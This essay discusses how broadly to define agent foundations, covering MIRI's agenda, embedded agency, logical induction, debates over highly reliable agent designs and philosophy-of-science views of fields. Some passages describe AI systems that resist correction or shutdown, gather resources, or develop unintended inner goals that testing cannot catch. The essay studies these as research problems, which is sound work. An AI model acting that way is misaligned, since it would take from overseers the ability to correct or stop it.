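# How Broadly to Define Agent Foundations: Shared Questions, Many Methods and the Limits of the Field

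## What agent foundations is and why its scope has to be decided

Agent foundations is conceptual and mathematical research into what makes something an agent and how agents reason, choose and pursue goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the name for its own research programme, which drew mostly on decision theory and logic. Other researchers have since used the name for work that looks rather different. Most of them came to the subject through AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and they hope a better theory of agents will help.

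In the loose sense, an agent is a system whose behaviour can be understood as pursuing a goal, such as a chess program or a person looking for their keys. Researchers disagree about what else counts. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook includes anything that acts in an environment, and its examples, which Willison (2025) reproduced, include worms, thermostats, companies and countries. Other researchers reserve the word for systems with more abilities.

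People also disagree about whether agency is a property of the system at all. *What is an agent?*, an explainer for newcomers, describes the view that calling something an agent is a stance an observer takes. On this view, people describe a neighbour by her goals because they don't know the mechanism behind her decisions. A superintelligence that could predict her from the mechanism alone would not need to refer to her goals. Disagreement over the field's scope therefore begins with the meaning of "agent".

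### Agents inside the world they reason about

Economists and computer scientists already have theories of choice, so it is fair to ask why anyone needs another. Decision theory studies which option an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. The usual method is to choose the action with the highest expected value. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In the standard model, the agent takes an action, the environment returns an observation and a reward, and the cycle repeats.

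*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that the standard models of rational choice make assumptions that no physical agent meets. It illustrates them with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. Alexei is outside the game and can hold all of it in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be, and he never has to think about himself.

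AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal reinforcement learner, is the mathematical version of Alexei. It considers every program that could have produced what it has observed and weights each program of length ℓ by 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward under that mixture. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But AIXI itself is uncomputable, so no machine inside any of those environments could run it.

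A real robot is like Emmy, Alexei's counterpart, who lives in the world she is trying to change. Emmy is smaller than that world, so she can't store even one complete hypothesis about it. This is a problem for ordinary Bayesian reasoning, which starts with many complete hypotheses and eliminates those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy is also made of the same kind of parts as everything around her, so she can alter herself and has to judge whether an alteration would leave her goals intact. There may also be copies of her. If a second robot runs the same code and has had the same experiences, it is unclear whether Emmy should choose as if she controlled both. Researchers use the term "embedded agency" for these problems, which an agent faces because it is part of the world it reasons about.

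Under these conditions, the usual method of comparing options by expected value can fail even for a trivial choice. Suppose an agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, cares only about money, and knows its own workings well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. To calculate the expected value of taking the five, it needs a probability conditional on an event to which it assigns probability zero. The formula P(B|A) = P(B and A) / P(A) then gives 0/0, which is undefined.

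An agent that reasons by logical proof can fail in worse ways than getting stuck. Demski and Garrabrant describe a seemingly safe program that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five I get x, and if I take the ten I get y". It takes the five if it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, and otherwise takes the ten.

Now let S be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If a proof of S existed, the program would find it and take the five. "I take the ten" would then be false, and in classical logic a false statement implies anything, including "I get 0". So if S is provable, S is true, and the program can prove this about itself. By Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, any system that can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. A proof of S therefore exists, and a program with enough time to search will find it and take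 the five dollars.

The example shows that an obvious formal recipe for choosing fails once an agent can reason about its own code. A theory of choice for such agents needs some account of what would happen if the agent acted otherwise, and the recipe doesn't supply one. The example is still a toy, since hardly anyone proposes to build robots that choose by proof search, and people manage to take the ten without any theory.

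### The subjects that agent foundations draws on

Anyone deciding the scope of agent foundations will have to consider subjects such as decision theory, embedded agency and logical uncertainty. Logical uncertainty is doubt about statements whose truth logic has already settled, such as whether a particular 400-digit number is prime. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for such doubt because it assumes that a reasoner sees every consequence of its beliefs at once. Alexei has no logical uncertainty. He may not know which game he is playing, but he knows what every button does in any given game.

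Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a system can infer from data, how much data it needs and what sort of solution it reaches. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats it as a separate research area in its Alignment Project. One puzzle in this area is why training runs with identical architectures can produce quite different models, some of which memorise their data while others generalise from it.

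Causal models are diagrams, usually with equations attached, that record which variable influences which. Researchers can use them to calculate what would change if somebody intervened on part of the system. *Announcing ILIAD* (2024), the notice for a conference on the theory of alignment, describes a group of researchers who use causal models to study agents and their incentives.

Research on natural abstractions concerns how a system acquires concepts, and whether two very different minds, such as a person and a neural network, would form concepts similar enough for one to translate the other's.

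Classifications are inconsistent about whether all this belongs to agent foundations or sits next to it. The *Theory* page of the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* for 2025, a survey of research in the area, has an entry for agent foundations with 10 papers. Natural abstractions has a separate entry with another 10, even though the description of agent foundations includes "abstractions" and "concepts" among its topics. A third entry, with 6 papers, covers the learning-theoretic agenda, a programme led by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy that aims to develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. The page could therefore support a count of 10 papers for the field, or 26 if all three entries are included. Similarly, Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* places causality inside the field, while Iliad's notice for a larger conference five months later places it beside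 the field.

### Who has to draw the boundary

In an older field, people can mostly tell what belongs from the textbooks and degree courses. Agent foundations has no such settled core. In a dialogue on how paradigms form, Alex Altair and Elizabeth say that people often call it "pre-paradigmatic", and one meaning they suggest for a paradigm is a set of methods that people agree solve problems. Without a paradigm, particular people have to decide what counts as agent foundations, and the rule they use, whether written down or not, is the field's scope.

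Conference organisers need a definition of the field because they can admit only a few people. Iliad, an organisation that supports mathematical research on alignment, planned its five-day Agent Foundations conference of March 2026 for about 35 people, all of whom had to apply. *Agent Foundations 2025 at CMU* invited papers as well as applications for the previous year's event. With so few places, admitting someone who works on causal models leaves one fewer for a logician.

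Journal editors face the same decision. The Alignment Journal, which announced its editorial board in 2026, has eight senior editors who settle questions of scope by consensus. Its list of welcome topics puts "decision theory, game theory, and agent foundations" on one line, and causal inference and learning theory on separate lines. For now the editors are unlikely to review cognitive science or mathematical psychology. If someone submitted a psychological account of how goals arise, its chance of being reviewed could depend on whether the editors saw it as a contribution to the theory of agents or as psychology.

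The founders of the Alignment Journal had already called "AI Alignment" itself "a broad and often contested label", and they deliberately chose to start with foundational research. That seems sensible, because authors can plan around a boundary that the editors have published, even if it is debatable.

A written scope lets funders turn down ineligible projects before anyone spends a month on a proposal. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, ends a call for research on the safety of multi-agent AI systems with a list of topics that are out of scope. Smaller donors often have only the applicant's description. Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* is a funding request with options from $180,000 for a seminar to about $1.6 million for a full fellowship. One of the people behind it describes his field as theoretical or agent foundations research.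 A donor who wants to support agent foundations has to judge whether the seminar counts.

The seminar took place with thirty participants, and it shows how much a teacher's idea of scope can matter. In *AFFINE*, their 2026 retrospective, the organisers say they told participants to look for "ambitious, holistic theory work" and to leave empirical projects alone. They reasoned that funding and status reward output that outsiders can easily assess, which pulls newcomers towards the easier sub-problems. The organisers offer no measurements to support this diagnosis, but a course designer who shared it would build a very different syllabus from one who didn't.

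By comparison, *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2026) describes a month-long alignment course for students with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. The course comes with solved exercises, coding problems and lecture notes on subjects such as singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. Neither programme has "agent foundations" in its name, but a student who took only one of them could easily leave with a lopsided idea of what theoretical work on agents and alignment looks like.

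### Four ways to define a field

People define fields by their questions, methods, lineage or purpose, usually without noticing which one they are using. Cosmologists share questions about the origin and structure of the universe, which they study with telescopes or mathematics. Statisticians share methods, which they apply to data as different as crop yields and court records. Psychoanalysis has a lineage that goes back to Freud. Medicine has the purpose of making patients better, and it can use techniques from any science to do so.

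All four kinds of definition are available for agent foundations.

The question-based definition defines agent foundations as all work on a short list of questions about agency, whatever the method. Nora Ammann proposed something close to this in Gietelink Oldenziel, MacDermott and Ammann (2023), *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*. The questions on the list are the field's leading questions, which its members try to answer and use to judge whether a piece of work is relevant.

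Agent foundations can be defined by its methods, as the study of agents with mathematical and philosophical tools. This definition fits the working day that Altair (2025) describes in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, which he spends reading mathematics, pacing about and trying to prove theorems.

By its lineage, it is MIRI's original programme and the direct continuations of that programme, which is the narrow definition.

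Under the purpose-based definition, agent foundations is theoretical work on agents that people do in order to align AI. *Self-study*, a reading list for newcomers, describes the field in roughly this way when it presents agent foundations as a route to alignment that would still hold for a superintelligence.

For much of the work, the choice of definition makes no difference. A MIRI researcher's proof about how an AI system could trust its successor belongs to the field under all four definitions. The definitions disagree about a paper by a statistician with no interest in AI who uses causal models to say when a bacterium can be said to have a goal. An editor who defines the field by its questions would send the paper out for review, while one who defines it by lineage or purpose would return it. An editor who defines it by methods would need a list of accepted methods to check whether causal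 models are included.

In practice, descriptions tend to mix these. The 2024 conference notice defined agent foundations both by its tools, including logic, game theory and theoretical economics, and by its aim of understanding how agents "reason, cooperate, believe and desire". This works well enough as an invitation, but it is much less helpful to an organiser deciding whether to include a paper that shares the aim and uses none of the tools.

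An organiser, editor, funder or teacher therefore has to decide which of these definitions to adopt, alone or in combination, and how much research the definition can cover before it stops helping them choose between papers.

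## Defining the field by its original research programme

The narrow definition limits agent foundations to MIRI's original programme and its direct continuations. Its attraction is that an editor can start from a single document. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out the problems MIRI wanted to solve and gives reasons for choosing them.

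### The technical agenda

Soares and Fallenstein start from the worry that a system much smarter than people would, by default, have reasons to gather resources and resist correction, whatever its goal. They divide the research into three parts. Work on highly reliable agent designs (HRAD) aims to build an agent that pursues the goals its designers give it, even in situations they never imagined. Work on error-tolerant designs aims to build one that lets its programmers fix their mistakes. Value specification is the problem of giving the agent the right goals.

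HRAD takes up most of the agenda and has four topics. Under "realistic world-models", Soares and Fallenstein ask how an agent can learn about a world that contains it, and how it can find the things it cares about in its model of that world. For example, designers might build an agent to make as much diamond as possible and define diamond as an arrangement of atoms. If the agent later adopts a quantum-mechanical model of physics, it needs a way to work out which parts of the new model correspond to the atoms in the old definition.

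The second topic is decision theory, and the example is a program playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Standard causal reasoning treats the copy's move as fixed, which makes defecting the better choice. But the copy will do whatever the program does, so both defect and do worse than if they had cooperated. A better theory would have to define what counts as a copy, which is hard because the opponent might run the same algorithm in another programming language, or make the same choice only 98% of the time.

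The third topic, logical uncertainty, comes up whenever an agent has to judge a plan without being able to work out all its consequences. The remaining topic, Vingean reflection, is named after the writer Vernor Vinge and concerns agents that reason about smarter agents. If a parent system could compute everything its successor would do, the successor would not be any smarter. The parent would like to argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning must also be sound. In formal logic, an argument of that kind leads to inconsistency.

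Soares and Fallenstein give error tolerance and value specification a few pages. Their toy problem for error tolerance is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, but has no incentive to press the button itself or to stop other people from pressing it. For value specification, they imagine a system trained on scenes of happy people labelled "good". The simplest rule that fits the labels might be that human-shaped things should look happy, and the system might then build a lot of smiling animatronics.

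In a section headed "Why These Problems?", the original research agenda says its problems were selected to be tractable, uncrowded, focused on alignment and unsafe to delegate to AI systems. It describes program verification as crucial for reliable software but leaves it out, mainly because plenty of people were already working on it.

These are good tests for a small institute choosing what to do next, but they define a field poorly. If many mathematics departments took up logical uncertainty, the topic would fail the "uncrowded" test even though the problem had not changed. An editor who uses the agenda to set the field's boundary is partly relying on a judgment about who was working on what in 2014.

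The "focused" test was debatable from the start. Soares and Fallenstein concede that decision theory and logical uncertainty sound to some people like general AI theory. They answer that these theories would help people design any intelligent system, but would make aligned ones markedly easier to design.

Soares and Fallenstein argue mainly by analogy with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, since no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through a tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the full tree, but the idea lets programmers see what their shortcuts are approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted similar foundations for general intelligence. That hope is reasonable, though the analogy can't show that general intelligence has such a compact description.

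### The four problems of "Embedded Agency"

Demski and Garrabrant later regrouped the agenda's problems under four headings. They called the result "largely a refactoring" of the agenda, and most of the old topics fit clearly under one of the new headings.

| Heading in "Embedded Agency" | Where the matter sat in the 2014 agenda |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
| Embedded world-models | Realistic world-models and logical uncertainty |
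| Robust delegation | Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification |
| Subsystem alignment | No section of its own |

Robust delegation covers any case where an agent hands work to something more capable, such as a successor or its own improved future self. Much of the discussion is about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once it is optimised for. The effect can be mild, as when the highest-scoring option owes part of its score to luck. It can also be sudden, because strong optimisation finds options far outside the range in which the measure was accurate.

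One partial remedy is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the best fraction f of a trusted set of actions instead of taking the option with the highest score. If the average error over the whole set is at most c, the agent overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. For example, if c is 0.2 points and f is a tenth, the limit is 2 points. Demski and Garrabrant like the idea but ask where the trusted set would come from. They also point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that are quantilizers.

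Subsystem alignment, the real addition, concerns conflicts inside a single agent. Machine learning searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may itself search for ways to reach some goal, and that goal may differ from the one its designers intended. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to evolution, which favoured reproduction but produced people who want many other things.

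Testing gives limited protection here. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs of length L print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait for a given L is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In the worst case, then, no practical amount of watching the program print 1s can establish that it is safe.

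Demski and Garrabrant also gave a different reason for doing the research. Soares and Fallenstein had listed things that would be useful to know for alignment, whereas "Embedded Agency" presents a central mystery about how agents work, with several smaller mysteries as ways into it. Demski and Garrabrant compare agent foundations to science and most other alignment research to engineering, although they say that curiosity isn't their ultimate motive. Anyone who defines the field by MIRI's programme therefore has to reconcile two founding documents that differ somewhat in content and give different accounts of what the work is for.

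### Where the name came from

The fullest account of the name "agent foundations" is in a comment on MIRI's work, quoted in the online discussion *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*. The opening post attributes the comment to "Rob", probably Rob Bensinger of MIRI's staff, since the commenter writes that "we" introduced the term.

He gives two reasons for the name. Some people, possibly including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, thought it better described the kind of research MIRI was doing. MIRI also wanted to distinguish its original agenda from a second one, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems" (2016). The original agenda has a 2014 report number, so MIRI presumably gave it its present title later.

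The same commenter thinks "agency foundations" might have been a better name. Developers almost certainly shouldn't make their first very capable AI system an agent in every sense, but they need to understand the components of agency, such as planning and self-modelling. The difference could matter to a conference organiser, because a paper on a system that plans well but has no open-ended goals sounds far more relevant to a theory of agency than to a theory of agents.

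The name is also used more narrowly than it once was. Issa Rice, who keeps a wiki on the subject, writes in *Agent foundations* that it was originally an umbrella term for all of MIRI's work, including error tolerance and value specification. MIRI seems to have spent most of its effort on HRAD, and Rice suspects that some people now use "agent foundations" to mean only that part. The request for alternatives to "agent foundations" had to be reworded to say "understanding agency" instead, because readers could take the original phrase to mean either MIRI's list of research directions or any attempt to understand agency.

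So even the narrow definition varies in breadth. A paper on the shutdown button belongs to the field if the field is the whole 2014 agenda, but not if the field is HRAD. It also belongs if "Embedded Agency" sets the boundary, because Demski and Garrabrant list correctability among the problems of robust delegation.

### What a shared list of problems made possible

The agenda gave the people working on it a common vocabulary and questions precise enough that they could tell when a proposed answer failed. The best example of the resulting work is logical induction, a theory of how to hold sensible beliefs about mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

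In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein listed how to assign starting probabilities to logical sentences as an open problem. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive assignment, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski had shown, in a report for MIRI, that no computer could even approximate it. By 2016 five MIRI researchers, including Soares, had a method that a computer can run, at least in principle. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains it briefly.

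If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then that fact follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory requires a consequence to be at least as probable as the statement that implies it. A reasoner who obeyed this rule would have to be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it.

Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this problem by treating beliefs as prices in a market. Each sentence φ has a share that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the reasoner posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1, which is also its probability for φ. Anyone may buy or sell at that price. Meanwhile, a theorem prover derives consequences from some trusted axioms. By day n it has produced a finite list Dₙ of proved sentences, and the list only grows.

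A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if a computer can work out the orders for day n in time polynomial in n, such as n³ rather than 2ⁿ. Nobody knows the truth of every sentence the trader has bet on, so its holdings have a range of possible values, one for each assignment of true and false consistent with Dₙ. The trader exploits the market if the top of that range rises without limit over time while the bottom never falls below some fixed level.

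The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A reasoner whose prices meet it is a logical inductor.

Suppose a reasoner kept charging 30 cents for "the nth digit of π is a 7", for larger and larger n. A trader could sell one share in each of these sentences and pay out a dollar on about one in ten, making an average profit of 20 cents a share and a total profit that grows without limit. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so its prices have to approach 10 cents, assuming there is no efficient way to predict the digits. If the price of a single sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high indefinitely, so every price also has to settle.

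The full-length paper, *Logical Induction* (2016), proves that a single reasoner can avoid exploitation by every efficient trader. For any one trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades because it treats those prices as correct. The proof lists the traders and combines their orders into one "supertrader", which includes more traders each day. The reasoner then posts prices at which the supertrader makes no trades.

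Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve properties that a good reasoner about logic should have, many of them from earlier literature. They designed logical inductors to have only two, computability and resistance to exploitation, and the other ten follow. But the guarantees for logical inductors concern the long run, so they give little help in judging the probability assigned to a statement on a particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call their work a partial solution and admit that the way their algorithm updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

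The result also shaped later problems. One that Demski and Garrabrant list as open is how to combine logical uncertainty with Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it saw any evidence.

Logical induction is a good argument for working on a narrow list of problems with a wide range of tools. The betting argument behind it goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, and the philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells had already called for a weaker version that a limited reasoner could satisfy. Other parts came from mathematical logic and computer science. The agenda contributed by getting several people to work on the same question long enough to combine these ideas.

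### Disagreement about how the work would help

Defining a field by one institute's programme also means adopting that institute's reasons for thinking its problems matter. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, collected four arguments for HRAD and found that its supporters were often unclear about which one they were making.

The most modest argument is "incidental utility", the claim that HRAD research has some value for AI safety, whether or not other research has more. Wei Dai, for example, has said that decision theory can help people understand how an AI system with a flawed decision procedure might go wrong. The argument is easy to defend but of little use to a funder choosing between projects. One objection is that better theories of reasoning could speed up AI development and leave less time for alignment. Dai has cited this as a reason for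 giving up research on decision theory.

"Deconfusion" is the argument that people can't align advanced AI while they lack basic concepts for thinking about agency, much as nobody could have planned a trip to the Moon before calculus. The argument doesn't require a finished theory, but the researcher Rohin Shah objects that without a precise one, there are too many steps between an insight and a safer system. Others say that machine learning research or cognitive psychology might clear up the same confusion.

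*We are confused about agency* raises a more basic objection. Economists, game theorists and learning theorists have already written a great deal about agency, and the essay gives about 65% confidence to the view that "confused" is the wrong description. The five-and-ten problem suggests gaps in the existing theory, but a theory can have gaps even if its basic concepts are sound.

Rice and Manheim distinguish two further arguments that depend on a precise theory. "Precise specification" is the hope for a theory that lets people understand and predict how at least one advanced AI system will act, which they could then build from the ground up. "Prediction" is the hope for a theory that does this for every advanced system, including those that other people have built by methods they barely understand. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had argued for prediction, though some critics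 seemed to assume that this was MIRI's aim. They did find one supporter outside MIRI, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth.

Critics reply to both that good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, a view the alignment researcher Paul Christiano seems to hold. They add that even if somebody found such a theory, it might be no use on real machines.

Except for incidental utility, each of these arguments is meant to show that HRAD is the most important kind of safety research and that smarter-than-human AI cannot be aligned without it. An editor could publish good papers on logical uncertainty without believing any of that. But most of the people who drew up the list of problems believed something like it, and an editor who uses the list to define the field is trusting their judgment about what to leave out.

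Open Philanthropy, which had funded MIRI, had to decide how far to trust it. Daniel Dewey, who led its work on technical AI safety, published his assessment in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write a detailed case for HRAD. They ended up with a simple argument that people who don't understand what they are building will make mistakes, and that with advanced AI even small mistakes could be catastrophic. Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying, but he saw only about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help to align early advanced AI systems if little other alignment research took place. Taking other alignment research into account, he put the chance at about 10%.

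Dewey's main reason was that he knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone design or repair an AI system. He also thought it more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people approve of. Much of his remaining hope for HRAD came from the chance that advanced AI would look quite unlike the machine learning of the time. Nine years later the leading systems are still trained neural networks, so that chance looks smaller now.

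Nate Soares, quoted by Rice and Manheim, answered that the research should help "in a gestalt way" with many different failures. That may be right, but it is hard to imagine an observation that would count against it.

Dewey was also troubled that so few AI researchers outside MIRI championed the work. This is weaker evidence against it than it looks, as he partly recognised. He believed MIRI's decision theory was good philosophy even though few professional philosophers had taken it up, and he attributed their lack of interest to social dynamics and poor communication. Rice and Manheim similarly observe that none of the academic disciplines HRAD touches has embraced or fully evaluated it. When nearly everyone who works on a programme belongs to one institute, outsiders have trouble telling whether they ignore it because it is weak or because they have never engaged with it.

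Dewey still wanted enough HRAD work to continue that people would find out if he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was already about the right size for that. In *Daniel Dewey on MIRI's Highly Reliable Agent Design Work*, a discussion of his assessment, one commenter quotes Victoria Krakovna's case for a portfolio of approaches. She argued that MIRI's research was useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring. That is a good reason to fund the programme, but not to treat it as the whole field.

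### Dependence on one institute

Scott Garrabrant estimates that MIRI had about four public-facing agent foundations researchers on average over a decade. A group that small can easily agree on its problems, but a single management decision can end it. MIRI announced in a 2024 strategy update that it was ending its agent foundations team.

The narrow definition still works for some purposes, such as teaching a course on the history of these ideas or awarding a grant to finish one of the listed problems. But an organiser who wants to include new research can no longer go by what the team at MIRI is doing. She has to judge whether a paper by someone elsewhere continues the programme. The natural way to do that is to check whether it addresses the same problems, which comes close to defining the field by its questions.

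## Defining the field by its leading questions

Ammann's version of the question-based definition allows a broad range of methods, background knowledge and assumptions, but calls for "relative narrowness in terms of the leading questions". An organiser who took her advice would care more about what an applicant is trying to find out than about whether they use decision theory or neuroscience.

She and the other two participants in the 2023 dialogue began by loosely describing the field as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of "agency, intelligent behavior and alignment". That description could include much of cognitive science, so the field has to be narrowed mainly by its questions. The participants said little about what those questions were, which disappointed at least one reader, Thomas Kwa.

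### The argument for many methods and few questions

Ammann starts from the premise that agency and intelligent behaviour are probably messy and full of detail. Every scientific method leaves some detail out. An economist who models a shopper as maximising utility ignores how long the shopper hesitates, and a neuroscientist who scans the shopper's brain may ignore the prices. Omitting details is harmless if they don't matter, but Ammann also assumes that nobody knows in advance which details of agency are safe to ignore, or in which contexts. Someone using a single method could therefore leave out something essential and never notice. She proposes studying the same phenomenon with several methods and comparing the results, which she calls triangulation.

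The word comes from surveying. A surveyor can locate a distant hilltop by taking its bearing from two places and marking where the lines cross. Both bearings must be of the same hill, and the result is imprecise if the two places are close together. Ammann's argument depends on similar conditions.

Suppose a decision theorist, a game theorist and a theoretical economist all conclude that an agent will resist attempts to change its goals. All three usually start from an agent with consistent preferences and a clear boundary between itself and its surroundings. If real agents aren't like that, all three could be wrong for the same reason. An organiser who invites all three therefore gets something closer to one viewpoint than three. A biologist who studies how a mass of cells comes to act as a single organism can't take the boundary for granted, so they would add a better second viewpoint.

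Researchers can correct one another only if their results are about the same thing. A shared question is the obvious way to arrange that, which justifies keeping the field's questions narrow. Ammann adds that researchers also need places to meet and compare notes, which she calls "surface area". Without that contact, a field could have many methods but no triangulation between them.

The participants also discuss another argument for variety, which treats research more like venture capital. Small groups build up specialised knowledge over many years, and outsiders can't easily tell which groups are promising, so funders should make a wide range of very specific bets. Ammann thought all three participants accepted some version of this. But the two arguments lead to different budgets, because a funder who believes in triangulation has to pay for workshops to help the groups understand each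 other, while a funder who needs only one winning bet can leave the specialists alone.

The weakest step in Ammann's argument is the inference that researchers should use several methods at once because they don't know which details matter. They could also push one simple method until it fails and then look at where it failed, which may suit a field with very few researchers. Both sides can cite logical induction as support, since a small team developed it using tools borrowed from many sources.

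Even if the argument succeeds, it is about how to study agency well. It doesn't follow that everyone who studies agency in one of these ways belongs to the same field.

### What philosophers of science say about fields and problems

The idea that problems hold a subject together is much older than agent foundations. Karl Popper wrote in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962) that people are students of problems, and that problems may cut across the borders of any discipline. A geologist who wants to estimate the chance of finding oil in a district needs mathematics, physics and chemistry. Less obviously, an atomic physicist may need a geological survey to test a prediction about which atoms are stable. Popper thought disciplines were separate partly because of history and the convenience of organising teaching and appointments, and partly because theories tend to grow into unified systems.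 In philosophy, he would accept any method whose results people could discuss rationally.

Popper therefore supports Ammann's openness about methods. But he thought classifying disciplines was fairly unimportant, so he is less helpful to people who have to draw a boundary, such as an editor deciding whether to accept a paper.

He also admitted that a problem can "belong" to a discipline in some sense. The oil problem belongs to geology because it arises from the kind of discussion geologists have. By the same reasoning, a question about goals would belong to agent foundations because it came out of the discussion MIRI started. So the question-based definition still depends partly on lineage, because whoever chooses the questions will probably choose the ones their predecessors were arguing about.

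In *Interfield Theories* (1977), Lindley Darden and Nancy Maull gave a more exact account of what a field is. They said a field has a central problem, facts related to that problem, expectations about what sort of explanation would solve it, and techniques. Many fields also have their own concepts, laws and theories. The central problem of genetics, for example, is to explain patterns of inheritance, and its main technique is artificial breeding. Cytologists, who study cells, rely mostly on the microscope.

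Darden and Maull count people as members of a new field if they used its techniques to solve its central problem, and exclude people who worked on the same problem in other ways. By this standard, a logician and a neuroscientist who both study how goals work would probably belong to separate fields with a shared interest.

Geneticists and cytologists were once in that position, since both wanted to explain heredity. Geneticists had postulated genes but had no technique for locating them, while cytologists could study the physical contents of the cell. The theory that genes are in or on the chromosomes connected the two fields and answered a question geneticists could not have settled alone.

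This is good evidence for comparing methods, but it also shows that people can compare them without belonging to one field. However, geneticists and cytologists each already had a technique that worked on their own problem, and researchers on agency don't. Darden and Maull say that a field emerges when someone recognises a promising way to solve an important problem and a line of research follows. Researchers haven't agreed on any such way to study agency, so for now a list of questions may be the most they can share. It seems reasonable to adopt the question-based definition provisionally, and to include methods in it again if one starts to outperform the others.

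The list will need revising too. Early cytologists wanted to know what the basic units of organisms were. After cell theory answered that question, cytology continued as a field, with new questions about the different types of cell and their parts.

The philosopher Larry Laudan judged scientific progress by how well theories solve problems. According to Noretta Koertge's summary in *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, he gave a theory credit for the number and importance of the problems it solves, and marked it down for the anomalies and conceptual problems it creates. In *The Philosophy of Progress* (1981), a reply to his critics, Laudan also argued that scientific methods change over time. For instance, scientists have revised how they handle experimental error, and in many periods they put little emphasis on surprising predictions. If he is right, anyone who defines a field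 by its current methods should expect the definition to become outdated.

*A review of Laudan's Progress and its Problems*, by Paul Feyerabend, quotes Laudan's definition of a research tradition. The definition includes assumptions about the appropriate methods for investigating a domain, so Laudan did not separate problems from methods altogether. He also conceded that his model still needed clear criteria for telling one problem from another and for weighing their importance. Anyone writing a short list of questions will run into both difficulties.

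D. H. Mellor makes a simpler objection in *Some Problems about Solving Problems*, which is that solving problems doesn't distinguish scientists from cooks or Zen masters. Any action can count as solving some problem, even if it is only how to pass the time. A field that admits all work on "problems about agency" has the same weakness, since almost anything a person or machine does could raise such a problem.

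### Three lists that barely overlap

Alex Altair offers a short list of core questions for agent foundations. He asks how having goals works, how stable goals are, and how retargetable they are (how easily someone can point a system at a different goal). He also asks whether people can make systems that optimise strongly but within limits. In his view, another field covers what human goals are and how an AI system could learn to imitate a person. This division would exclude much of the original agenda's work on value specification.

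A community wiki for alignment researchers has a longer list of ten entries, drawn mostly from "Embedded Agency". They include how a mind can reason about a world too large to consider in full, how it should choose between actions when it can reason about its own code, and what it should conclude from the fact that it exists. Another is whether a theory of rational preference could relax the axioms that economists use to justify utility functions.

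An explainer for newcomers lists only three example questions: what components an agent must have, whether anyone can predict which systems will be agents and how they will behave, and which designs tolerate human error.

The only topic clearly on all three lists is whether people can correct or redirect an agent. Logical uncertainty isn't on Altair's list, so an organiser who treated the list as complete might well turn away the paper on logical induction. Altair probably wouldn't want that, since he was giving examples. The paper would easily fit the wiki's list, but that list follows MIRI's programme so closely that a field defined by it would be only a little wider than under the narrow definition. A question-based definition therefore settles rather little about what belongs in the field until somebody writes down the questions.

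The lists also illustrate Laudan's difficulty in counting problems. A funder could count the wiki's entry on decisions as one problem or three, because it covers reasoning about actions not taken, cooperation between agents that can read each other's source code, and dealings between agents of unequal intelligence.

In the Moonshot Alignment Program's *Theoretical Agent Foundations*, a guide for people who want to do this research, participants instead look for "robust yet simple mathematical definitions" of wanting, agency, learning and preference. The definitions should describe mechanisms that could exist in a human brain. The task is clear, but it fixes the form of the answer in advance, and a researcher who suspected that wanting has no simple definition would struggle to know what to produce.

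### What makes a good leading question

A leading question should make sense to people who don't share a formalism. If researchers need causal graphs even to state the question, only people who use causal graphs can work on it, and no one using another method can produce an answer to compare with theirs. The answers can still be technical, as with the question "Where are the genes?", which is easy to understand but took microscopes to answer.

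A leading question should also exclude some respectable work, or it will be open to Mellor's objection. An editor can check this by trying to name a good recent paper on minds or machines that doesn't help answer the question. If she can't think of one, the question won't help her choose between submissions.

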